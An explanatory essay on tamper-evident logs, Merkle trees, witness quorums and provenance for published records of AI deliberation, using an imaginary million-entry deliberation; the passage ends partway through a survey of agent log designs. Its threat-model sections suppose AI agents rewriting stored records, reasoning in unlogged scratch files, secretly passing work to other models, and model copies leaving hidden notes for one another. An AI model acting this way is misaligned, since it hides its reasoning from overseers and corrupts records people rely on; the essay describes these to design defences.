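# Tamper-evident logs and verifiable provenance for records of AI deliberation

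## What a deliberation record must show

Tamper-evident logging means keeping records so that anyone who changes them later leaves a trace. Provenance is the history of who or what produced a document, when, and by what process. Both matter for a fairly new kind of document, the deliberation record. It consists of the prompts, model outputs, tool results and conclusions that an operator publishes after AI systems have worked through a moral or political question at length. The operator is the party that runs the models, such as an AI company, a government or a university. Most of the people whom the operator asks to accept the conclusion will not have followed the reasoning, so they need grounds for believing that the record is what the operator says it is.

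The best-known setting for such a request is the "long reflection", an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. In a 2018 interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he allowed for a million years.

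Those figures assume that people do most of the thinking at their own pace. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, has the impression that thinkers in the field now take shorter estimates, of weeks or months, seriously. He attributes the change to assumptions about how much of the work AI systems would do. *For A Deep Reflection* says that at some point AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* says that deliberation might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on going through all of it themselves and will not defer to AI advisers, or it might take only months.

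Writers disagree about how far people should defer to AI. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions once they have passed a series of tests, partly because events during a rapid technological transition may move too fast for human decision-makers. MacAskill was more cautious in 2018. In the second interview that MichaelA quotes, he called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply the arguments and leave the judgement to people, or that people hand it over very gradually. Torges separates learning, which AI can speed up enormously, from changes in a person's values, which come only through lived experience. On that view, reflection can be shortened to months only if people hand nearly all of it to AI, and Torges doubts that they should.

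Even the cautious version leaves people with many arguments they did not work out themselves, and leaves a lot of power with whoever runs the models. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects people to pass more and more of their decisions to AI systems, and that a handful of companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion.

Authenticity matters more for the parts of a record that readers cannot check for themselves. If a reader can follow an argument from premises to conclusion, its quality does not depend on who wrote it. But a reader who cannot retrace the whole argument relies on facts about the process, such as that a particular model did the work, or that nobody discarded runs that reached the opposite conclusion. The text alone cannot establish those facts, because a false record can read exactly like a true one.

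The examples throughout come from one imaginary case. An operator publishes a deliberation of 1,048,576 entries (single items such as a prompt, an output or a tool result). All the entries come from one run, meaning one execution of the deliberation from its starting prompt to its conclusion. The operator also says that 20 independent reruns of the same question reached the same conclusion. (1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20, a convenient size for the trees of digests that public logs use. The number of reruns is 20 by coincidence.) If an entry averages 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the main run contains about a billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 18 years to finish it.

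### Four claims and who might falsify them

A sceptical reader of this record would want the operator to show four things:

1. The record is unaltered since publication.
2. The record is complete.
3. The named model produced the outputs.
4. The 20 claimed independent reruns ran separately.

The claims are distinct, and evidence for one may not support the others. The operator, the AI itself, and whoever later keeps the archive are also open to suspicion.

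Later keepers of an archive have the most opportunity to alter a record after publication. Archives outlive the institutions that set them up, and whoever holds the files in thirty years may wish that the deliberation had come out differently. The operator could also alter the record much sooner, by quietly rewriting a weak step a week after critics find it, and so could an AI agent with write access to the storage. The first claim, that the record has not been altered since publication, does not rule out changes the operator made before publishing it.

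A record can be incomplete because entries are missing from a run or because whole runs are missing. The operator is the party most likely to leave out runs, because it sees all the results before choosing which to publish. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the question in 60% of runs. An operator who discards every "no" needs only about 33 runs, on average, to collect 20 genuine records that agree. The AI could do part of its reasoning where nothing logs it, such as in a scratch file or in messages to another agent, and the operator would then publish an incomplete record in good faith. The keeper of the record can also delete or lose files.

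An operator might run a different model under the advertised name to save money, use a version with extra training towards a favoured answer, or have staff edit the outputs by hand. An AI agent with network access could pass some of its work to another model without telling anyone. A later keeper could relabel the record so that its conclusion appears to come from a more respected system.

An operator could fake the reruns by copying one run 20 times with cosmetic changes, or slip a summary of the first run into the prompts of the rest. Copies of a model that share storage could leave notes for one another, and a record keeper could add reruns that never took place. If the runs were kept separate, their agreement is evidence that the conclusion did not depend on chance in a single run. But all 20 use the same model, so any bias from its training will appear in all of them, and their agreement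 is not equivalent to that of 20 independent judges.

### The basic tools

A *hash function* takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. A reader who writes down the digest of a million-entry record on the day it is published can therefore hash the record again years later and check whether even a comma has changed. The reader has to get the digest from somewhere safe, because anyone who can rewrite the record can also compute a new digest for it.

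A *digital signature* ties a digest to the holder of a secret key. In a small example of the RSA signature scheme, the operator publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a digest of 4, the operator raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16 and dividing by 33, which leaves the original digest, 4, as the remainder. If somebody changes the record so that its digest becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. An outsider could work out the secret in seconds with numbers this small, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. A valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for the data, or that someone stole the key. It doesn't show that the data are true, since an operator can also sign a false record.

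A *commitment* lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose one run has ended in "yes", and the operator wants to commit to that answer before the other runs finish but keep it secret for now. The operator joins "yes" to a long random string and publishes the digest of the two together. Without the random string, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which digest matched. The operator later discloses both the answer and the string, and readers recompute the digest to check that it matches. To switch to "no", the operator would have to find a second input with the same digest.

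*Model weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model turns input into output. A toy model might have two weights, 0.8 and −0.3, and score a sentence by multiplying them by the counts of two particular words and adding the results. With counts of 1 and 2, the score is 0.2. Changing the second weight to −0.5 makes the score −0.2, so if positive scores mean approval and negative scores mean disapproval, the result changes from approval to disapproval. In a check, "the named model" has to mean a particular set of weights, because a company can change the weights behind a product without changing the product's name. An operator unwilling to release the weights can still publish a commitment to them.

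A language model writes by *token sampling*. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The policy is" the model gives "just" a probability of 0.5, "unjust" 0.3 and "unclear" 0.2. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "just" if the number is below 0.5, "unjust" if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and "unclear" if it is higher. The draws come from a formula that imitates chance, and the formula's starting number is called the *seed*. Python's standard generator returns 0.134 as its first draw from seed 1, 0.639 from seed 42 and 0.844 from seed 0, which would give "just", "unjust" and "unclear" respectively. The model uses the chosen token when it computes the next set of probabilities, so one early draw can greatly change the rest of a long deliberation.

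### Replay and independent rerun

"Running it again" can mean either a replay or an independent rerun. A replay recomputes a run with the same inputs and seed to check that it gives the recorded output. An independent rerun starts over on the same question, with a new seed and no access to the other runs.

| | Replay | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and starting prompt | Same | Same |
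| Seed | The recorded one | A new one |
| Tool results | Copied from the record | Fetched afresh |
| Text to expect | Identical | Different |
| What success supports | The named model gave the recorded output | The conclusion does not depend on one seed |

A replay that differs from the recorded text needs an explanation, which may be fraud or a small difference in arithmetic between two chips. But an independent rerun should worry the reader if it matches the record word for word, because two long texts generated from different seeds will practically never be identical.

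If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, twenty independent reruns will all answer "yes" only about once in 27,000 attempts. A unanimous result would therefore be strong evidence that the model's actual rate is much higher than 60%. Twenty replays of a single "yes" run will all answer "yes" whatever the rate is. Those replays are useful evidence that the run is genuine, but they give no more information than a single run about how often the model answers "yes". An operator can also accidentally mistake replays for reruns. Some software turns off randomness and always picks the most likely token, so a new seed changes nothing and each supposed rerun amounts to a replay.

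### Four approaches

Torges remarks in a footnote that people may be able to audit some qualities of an AI adviser, but that they then need discernment to judge the audit. Each method of checking a record's authenticity likewise reduces the need to trust the operator but requires trust in something else, such as a group of outside observers, a chipmaker or a piece of mathematics. There are four main methods.

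With public logs, the operator adds signed digests of the record to an append-only list, built as a Merkle tree (a tree of digests), and outsiders watch the list for changes. With attested hardware, the chip that runs the model signs a statement (an attestation) about the software it loaded. With recomputation, outsiders with access to the weights replay some or all of the record and compare the outputs. With cryptographic proofs of inference, the operator attaches a mathematical proof to an output, showing that the model it committed to gives that output on the stated input. A reader can check the proof without running the model.

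## The case for public logs watched by outsiders

People who favour public logs want the keeper of a record to publish it in a way that lets outsiders notice any later change and prove it to everyone else, so that nobody has to rely on the keeper's honesty. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the design of the largest system of this kind, which covers the certificates that identify websites. It describes the logs as "untrusted", meaning that the system should work even if the people who run a log are dishonest.

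Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (December 2025) describes the arrangement as a way of borrowing time. The log's operator stakes its reputation on every entry, so users can rely on an entry now and leave the slow work of checking it until later. The operator's signature is evidence against it if it cheats.

In the imaginary deliberation, the operator would add its 1,048,576 entries to a public log on the day of publication. If the operator rewrote entry 500 a week later, the new version would not match the signed digest that outsiders already held.

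### Linked time-stamps

The method began as a way to date documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) takes the laboratory notebook as its model. A notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, so anyone who inserts or removes a page leaves marks. A computer file can be changed without leaving such marks.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" first considers a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Such a service can read its clients' documents, needs a great deal of storage, and can't vouch for a document if it loses the copy. If clients send only a digest of each document, the service can't read the documents and needs much less storage. If it also returns a signed and dated receipt, the client can check the receipt immediately and the service doesn't need to keep anything. However, the service could still sign a false date as a favour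 to a client.

Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking the receipts, so that each one includes the previous client's digest as well as the client's own. Suppose the operator submits the deliberation's digest on a Monday as the service's request 72, after a hospital's request and before a law firm's. Receipt 72 also includes the hospital's digest, and the law firm's receipt, number 73, also includes the operator's. The service tells the operator which client came next, so anyone who doubts the date can ask the law firm for receipt 73 and look for the operator's digest in it.

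If the operator bribed the service six months later to put the same Monday's date on a rewritten record, the law firm's receipt would still contain the digest of the old one. The service can't issue a receipt dated next month either, because the receipt would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta admit that one kind of fraud remains possible, in which the service invents a series of clients with linked receipts that is too long for even the most suspicious person to check to the end.

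Publicity makes that fraud much harder. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed combining many digests into one and printing it in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm. Surety, which Haber and Stornetta founded, opened a commercial service in January 1995 and printed a digest each week among the classified notices in the *New York Times*. To backdate a document to a week in 1996, a forger would have to replace the printed digest in every surviving copy of that week's issue.

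A time-stamp shows only that a document existed by a certain date, so an operator could get a valid time-stamp for a record it had already doctored. Haber and Stornetta suggest making the stamp part of the event that creates the document. In their example, a telephone exchange would need linking information from the previous call before it could put through the next one. The equivalent for a deliberation would be to log each entry as the model produces it.

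### Hash chains and the only copy

An operator can also link the entries within a single record. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the one before it. If H is the hash function, eᵢ is the text of entry i and dᵢ is its digest, then

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end.

If someone rewrites entry 500, its digest changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. The forger can put the new digest into entry 501, but that changes entry 501's own digest, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502. The forger has to update all 1,048,076 entries that follow.

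An ordinary laptop can hash the whole record, a few gigabytes of text, in under a minute. An operator who holds the only copy can therefore rewrite entry 500, recompute every later link, and publish an internally consistent chain. Only the final digest, which differs from the original, reveals the forgery. The chain therefore protects readers only if someone outside the operator's control has kept an earlier digest.

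More elaborate structures have the same weakness. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for the actions of AI agents on personal computers, using the tree structure described below. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine can stop the program, alter the stored data and rebuild the whole tree, and lists special hardware and copies of the root digest held elsewhere as future defences.

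*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect the log of a machine that is secure at first but is later taken over by an intruder. While still secure, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a keyed digest of the chain so far, which nobody can produce without the key. After each entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over just after entry 600,000 finds only the key for the next entry. Because the hash function can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the key for entry 500 or make a valid keyed digest for a rewritten version of that entry.

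Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the intruder can write anything from entry 600,001 onwards, and that no cryptographic method can stop the intruder from deleting the file. The trusted computer will only notice missing entries the next time the two machines communicate. The scheme would be useful against an AI agent that gains write access halfway through a deliberation. It does much less against an operator who is dishonest from the beginning, who could keep the first key and derive all the others from it. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest digests in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter logs on other people's machines too.

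Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption of early honesty in 2009. In the design that Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put forward, the party that keeps the log may be dishonest throughout. It signs a new commitment to the entire log whenever it adds an entry. The people who submit entries pass these commitments on to auditors, who can demand two kinds of proof. An *inclusion proof* shows that a given entry is in the log. A *consistency proof* shows that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. (Crosby and Wallach's own terms are "membership proof" and "incremental proof".)

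The design works only if at least one auditor is incorruptible and the auditors check the log. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," Crosby and Wallach write. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will examine an entry, it can alter that entry without being caught, however strong the cryptography is.

With an ordinary hash chain, an auditor has to follow the links one by one from the entry in question to the latest digest. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million entries, whereas their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes. The prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so adding the whole example record would take ten minutes.

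### A Merkle tree worked by hand

The efficiency comes from arranging digests in a tree, called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, the *root*, is left. A *tree head* is the signed root together with the number of entries in the log.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic short enough to do on paper. To combine a left-hand digest L with a right-hand digest R, work out 3L + 7R and keep the last two digits. Let the digests of eight entries be 14, 27, 63, 50, 38, 91, 5 and 73. The first pair gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 27 = 231, so its digest is 31. The complete tree is:

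| Level | Digests, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 14, 27, 63, 50, 38, 91, 5, 73 |
| Pairs | 31, 39, 51, 26 |
| Groups of four | 66, 35 |
| Root | 43 |

Imagine a reader who trusts the root, 43, and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The reader hashes the text of entry 3 and gets 63. The log's operator then supplies three more digests, 50, 31 and 35, as the inclusion proof:

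1. Combine 63 with its neighbour, 50. The sum is 3 × 63 + 7 × 50 = 539, which gives 39.
2. Combine 31, the digest of entries 1 and 2, with 39. The sum is 3 × 31 + 7 × 39 = 366, which gives 66.
3. Combine 66 with 35, the digest of entries 5 to 8. The sum is 3 × 66 + 7 × 35 = 443, which gives 43.

The result matches the root, and the reader never had to see the other seven entries. If someone had altered entry 3 so that its digest became 64, the same steps would have given 42, then 87, then 6.

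A consistency proof works in a similar way. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head when the log had only six entries. At that point the root combined 66 (entries 1 to 4) with 51 (entries 5 and 6), which gives 3 × 66 + 7 × 51 = 555, or 55. The log now has eight entries and its root is 43. To show that the first six entries are unchanged, the operator sends the auditor 66, 51 and 26:

1. Combine 66 with 51. The result is 55, the root that the auditor saved.
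2. Combine 51 with 26, the digest of the two new entries. The sum is 3 × 51 + 7 × 26 = 335, which gives 35.
3. Combine 66 with 35. The result is 43, the new root.

The proof works because the auditor uses the same 66 and 51 in both calculations. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the first four entries would now have the digest 87, and the new root would be 6. Sending 66 would then give the auditor the right old root but the wrong new one, and sending 87 would do the reverse.

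The toy function is insecure because anyone can find two pairs of numbers that give the same result. Real logs use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte digests. The design by Laurie and colleagues also adds the byte 0x00 in front of an entry before hashing it, and 0x01 in front of a pair of digests. Without these markers, a forger could pass off two joined digests as the text of an entry.

An inclusion proof needs one digest for each level of the tree below the root. The example had eight entries, or 2 to the power of 3, so it needed three digests. The imaginary deliberation has 2 to the power of 20 entries, so a proof for any entry needs 20 digests, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A journalist who wants to quote entry 500 can check it against the tree head with those 640 bytes and the text of the entry, without downloading the rest of the log, which is a few gigabytes. A consistency proof for a log of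 this size needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes. Doubling the length of the record adds only one digest to a proof. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 entries.

### Certificate Transparency

Public logs had their first large test on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a *certificate*, a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust many authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website.

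In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google did not learn of it for weeks, because there was no public list of issued certificates to check. Engineers at Google began work on such a list the same year and published the design as a technical standard in 2013.

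Under Certificate Transparency, an authority sends each certificate to several public logs before a website uses it. Each log replies with a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The certificate carries these promises, and browsers reject certificates that lack them. Other organisations run *monitors*, which download all new entries and recompute the root to check that it matches the signed tree head. A bank can ask a monitor to report any certificate issued in the bank's name. If a log fails to add a certificate as promised, the signed promise proves the failure.

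The logs make it hard for an authority to keep a false certificate secret, though they do not stop it from issuing one. In September 2015, Google's staff found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without a request from Google. Investigators eventually counted 187 certificates that Symantec had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's Chrome browser required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and extended the rule to every authority in April 2018. Firefox introduced a similar rule for its desktop version in February 2025. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, writes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that the system has led browsers to stop trusting several authorities, and that false certificates usually went unnoticed before it existed.

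The logs now handle far more entries than a deliberation is likely to produce. *Tuscolo CT log*, a status page from Geomys, a company that maintains open-source software, listed about 1.47 billion entries across five logs on 1 November 2026. They had gained 14.5 million in a day. At that rate, they would take less than two hours to add as many entries as the example record contains. An inclusion proof for the largest log, which has just over a billion entries, needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

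This success only partly carries over to deliberation records. The owner of a domain knows whether it asked for a certificate, so it can recognise a false one. Nobody outside the operator can do the same for a record of a deliberation. If staff rewrite a model's output before it reaches the log, the monitors will protect the rewritten version just as they would have protected the original. A log provides strong evidence that an entry has not changed since the operator logged it, but no evidence of which model wrote the entry or whether the operator left other entries out.

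Certificate Transparency also differs in that browsers enforce it. An authority that refuses to log its certificates cannot sell them, because browsers will reject them. Nothing comparable enforces the logging of deliberation records, so their readers would have to insist on it. A parliament, for example, might refuse to consider any AI deliberation that came without inclusion proofs.

Valsorda thinks the Go Checksum Database is a better model for new logs than Certificate Transparency. Google runs a service that supplies packages of code for the Go programming language, and it logs the name, version and digest of every package version the service has seen. The programmer's software checks an inclusion proof for each package it downloads. To slip altered code to one target, Google would have to put the altered code's digest in a public log, where the package's author could find it. The operator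 of a deliberation would likewise log its own material, and readers' software could check a proof each time somebody opened an entry.

None of this helps if nobody checks the log. Valsorda considers a log without monitoring as useless as a backup that nobody ever restores. A dull deliberation might attract no monitors, but a controversial one probably would, because people who disliked its conclusion would have a good reason to download the record and check it.

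### How a monitor caught a single wrong bit

Yeti 2022 was a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert, a certificate authority. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert. It had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of the log and computed a root that differed from the one Yeti had signed for a log of that size.

Ayer saw the alert the next morning and reported it to a public mailing list. Google's Chrome team had also noticed problems. Later that day Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose digest did not appear in the tree. DigiCert replied that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the tree head. To test this, Ayer took the correct digest and flipped its bits one at a time until the result matched a digest in the tree. The error was in the lowest bit of the first byte, which changed the byte's value from 183 to 182. Ayer told the mailing list that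 the most likely explanation was a hardware error caused by a cosmic ray or something similar.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It had already signed a root that depended on the wrong digest, and signing a different root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like fraud. The alternative was to find a certificate whose SHA-256 digest equaled the wrong value, which nobody knows how to do. DigiCert stopped adding entries, and browsers prepared to stop relying on the log.

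The incident is good evidence that monitoring can detect very small changes. One wrong bit among 65 million entries triggered an alert, and an outsider found it using public data. But the mathematics cannot show whether such an error is an accident or an attack. People accepted the innocent explanation because Ayer could reproduce the error and because a single flipped bit in a digest would not have helped a forger. Critics might be less forgiving of an operator whose deliberation log failed in the same way, particularly if the faulty entry was important.

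Web users noticed nothing, because browsers already required each certificate to carry promises from two to five logs, depending on how long it was valid. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, later announced that Chrome was retiring more Yeti logs after database failures that DigiCert could not repair. In May 2023 a flipped bit ended another DigiCert log, Nessie 2024. An operator who wants a deliberation record to survive such accidents should enter it in several logs run by different organisations.

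### Split views

So far, every outsider has seen the same log. A dishonest operator could instead show different outsiders different versions, which is called a split view. Suppose entry 500 contains an embarrassing argument. The operator builds one tree with the original entry and another with a milder version, and signs both tree heads. It shows the first tree to the critics who have already read the original, and the second to everyone else. Each group receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each tree is internally consistent.

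Two readers can expose the fraud by comparing tree heads. If both heads are for 1,048,576 entries but the roots differ, the operator must have signed two histories, and anybody can check the signatures. If the heads are for logs of different sizes, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce. The operator also has to keep up the deception for ever, because once the two trees differ at entry 500, no later tree can be consistent with both. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2024), a draft from the body that sets many internet standards, calls such a fork permanent and easy to detect if users have some other way to communicate.

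Most readers will never compare tree heads with other readers, though, and those shown the false version have no particular reason to suspect it. Crosby and Wallach suggested that auditors exchange the commitments they receive, or that the operator publish each one where everyone can see it, much as Surety did with its newspaper notices. Newer systems compare tree heads before readers see them.

### Witnesses and the quorum calculation

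A *witness* is an outside party that countersigns tree heads. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new head, the operator must include a consistency proof. The witness signs the new head only if the proof shows that the log has grown without changing any entries covered by the last head it signed. The reader's software rejects any tree head without enough witness signatures.

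Witnesses need very little storage or computing power because they do not read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post on a site for developers of transparency logs, stresses that a witness does not check whether a log's contents are legitimate. Monitors must do that, while witnesses make sure that monitors and readers see the same log.

Haber and Stornetta had a similar idea in 1991. In their second scheme, a document's digest determines which other clients must sign its time-stamp, so the document's author cannot choose signers who would collude. If one client in ten is dishonest and the scheme requires 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ different digests to find one that selects 20 dishonest clients. Modern witness networks instead require signatures from a certain number of witnesses on a fixed list.

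Let n be the number of witnesses on the list and t the number who must sign. For a split view to succeed, the operator needs t signatures on each of two conflicting tree heads, or 2t in total. If 2t is greater than n, at least 2t − n witnesses must have signed both heads. An honest witness never does this, because no valid consistency proof can connect the two.

With 15 witnesses and a requirement of 10 signatures, at least 2 × 10 − 15 = 5 witnesses must sign both heads, so the operator has to corrupt at least five to cheat. If exactly five are corrupt, they sign both heads, five honest witnesses sign the first without knowing about the second, and the other five honest witnesses sign the second.

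A higher requirement makes fraud harder, but it also makes it easier for a few absent witnesses to bring the log to a halt:

| Signatures required (t), with 15 witnesses | Witnesses who must sign both heads | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

If readers require signatures from only seven of the 15 witnesses, the operator can deceive them even when every witness is honest, by sending one tree head to seven witnesses and a different one to another seven. If readers require all 15 signatures, the operator would have to corrupt every witness, but one broken computer would stop readers from accepting new tree heads.

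The same calculation applies to an operator who changes old entries. To replace entry 500 a year after publication, the operator needs ten signatures on a tree head that conflicts with last year's. If the list of witnesses hasn't changed, at least five of the ten will have signed the old one. Witnesses also limit the damage if someone steals the log's signing key, as happened to one Certificate Transparency log in 2020. The thief could sign a false tree head but would still need the witnesses' signatures.

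An operator might also try to hide recent entries by giving monitors an old tree head, whose signatures would still be valid. Valsorda noticed that the first version of the keyserver's monitoring software did not guard against this. Checking the times that witnesses attach to their signatures fixed the problem and took about 15 lines of code.

The calculation depends on all readers using the same list of witnesses and the same requirement. If readers in one country rely on one set of 15 and readers in another rely on a completely different set, the operator can give each set its own version of the log without corrupting anybody. The witnesses must also be independent, since five witnesses who take orders from one company are no harder to corrupt than that company.

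### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Witnesses are much less widespread than logs. Certificate Transparency, by far the largest user of public logs, developed without witnesses. Browsers generally accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate without checking an inclusion proof. Valsorda counts stronger protection against split views among the main advantages of newer logs. Some engineers want to bring web certificates closer to the newer design. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a type of certificate with public logging built in.

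TrustFabric, the Google team that maintains the company's Certificate Transparency logs, created the first sizeable witness network, OmniWitness, which volunteers helped to run. It covered several logs of software, including the Go Checksum Database and a log of Android programs, but its organisers struggled to keep the participants' software and lists of logs up to date. TrustFabric then designed the ArmoredWitness, a small device that a custodian can plug in and largely leave alone. Transparency.dev reports that 15 of these devices are in use.

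If ten of the 15 devices had to sign, the quorum calculation shows that an operator would have to corrupt five. But TrustFabric operates the whole network, so Transparency.dev treats it as a single "reputational unit", a party whose reputation is at stake. Having custodians in different places gives some protection against theft or local pressure. TrustFabric also publishes the device's software and logs its updates, so outsiders could find a malicious update. A sceptical reader still has reason to count the devices as closer to one witness than to 15, and to be especially wary if the deliberation came from Google.

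Other organisations have joined in, sharing lists of logs through a site called Witness Network so that a log's operator can apply once and reach several witnesses. Sigsum, a project that logs signatures on software, has added support for these lists to its witness software. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that updates its lists every 15 minutes. *Certificate Transparency*, by the network operator IPng Networks, lists a testing witness and a staging witness, which engineers use to try out software before they rely on it. Google has development and staging witnesses, and says its production witness, the one meant for serious use, is still in preparation.

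An operator publishing a deliberation today could therefore get signatures from at least three organisations, though mostly from systems that their owners do not yet consider ready to be relied on heavily. If two of three witnesses must sign, any two sets of signers share at least 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 witness, so one corrupt witness would be enough for a split view. If all three must sign, the operator would have to corrupt all three, but any one of them could block new tree heads by going offline. Google's TrustFabric team also developed the software that IPng Networks uses, so a bug in it might affect more than one witness at once.

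For an important deliberation, the operator would do better to recruit witnesses specifically for it. Fifteen universities, newspapers, courts and rival AI companies would have few interests in common, and the operator could also invite some of its critics. Each witness would only have to store one tree head for the log and check a consistency proof of at most 672 bytes whenever the operator sent a new tree head.

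## What an entry holds and where it is captured

Witnesses can catch an operator who changes entry 500 after logging it. But the log's usefulness also depends on which details its entries hold, and the reliability of those details depends on the software that records them.

### How a deliberation becomes entries

Suppose the deliberation is about whether people alive today should accept lower incomes to benefit people born 200 years from now. A coordinating agent divides the question among ten other agents, each an instance of the same model with its own instructions. The agents argue, search for evidence, read one another's drafts and report to the coordinator, which writes the conclusion.

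The agents work at the same time, so their entries reach the log mixed together, and entry 501 may have nothing to do with entry 500. Position in the log shows only the order of arrival. To show how one entry led to another, each entry has to name its parents, meaning the entries the model read before writing it.

In entry 481, the coordinator tells agent 3 to find the best objection to the transfer. Entry 497 is agent 2's case for the transfer. Agent 3 reads both, and in entry 498 it asks a search tool for estimates of long-run economic growth. The tool returns 1.5% a year in entry 499. In entry 500, agent 3 argues that at this rate people in 200 years will be about 20 times as rich as people today, so the transfer would take from poorer people to give to richer ones.

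Entry 500 is an output, the kind of entry that needs the most fields:

| Field | Value in entry 500 | What a checker loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Digest of the weights, and the version of the software that ran them | A way to tell the named model from a cheaper or retrained one |
| Input context | Digest of the exact text the model read | A way to detect unlogged instructions |
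| Output | Agent 3's argument in full | The text to compare with a replay |
| Seed and sampling settings | Seed 42, temperature 1 | The ability to replay the output |
| Tool results | Entry 499, with its source | A way to tell bad evidence from a misreading of good evidence |
| Parent entries | 1 (the standing instructions), 481, 497, 498 and 499 | The path of an argument from one agent to another |
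| Time | 14:03:07 UTC on 9 March | A time to compare with the witnesses' own |

To test the input, a checker joins the text of the five parent entries in the published format, hashes the result and compares it with the digest in entry 500. If the model had also read an unlogged sentence such as "Go easy on the transfer", the digests would differ, provided that the logging software hashed what the model read. Storing a digest and a list of parents also takes less space than storing the input. If half of the entries are outputs and the model reads 50,000 tokens before each one, copying every input in full would add about 100 gigabytes to a record of a few gigabytes.

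The seed can't reproduce the output without the sampling settings. The best known of these is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.5 for "just", 0.3 for "unjust" and 0.2 for "unclear", and seed 42's draw of 0.639 gave "unjust". At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. They become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so the same draw gives "just".

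The record needs a copy of each tool result because a later search may return something different. If the only surviving source put growth at 0.5% a year, people in 200 years would be less than three times as rich as people today, and agent 3's figure of 20 times would look like a mistake.

### Four log designs

Engineers published several log designs for AI agents in 2026. Most are for agents that make payments, change databases or sign contracts, so they are not fully suited to recording deliberation.

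In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposes that an independent custodian keep the log instead of the operator. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF design for registers of signed statements. The operator signs a record of each action and sends it to the custodian. The custodian checks that the record follows on from the last one, adds it to an append-only hash chain and returns a signed receipt.

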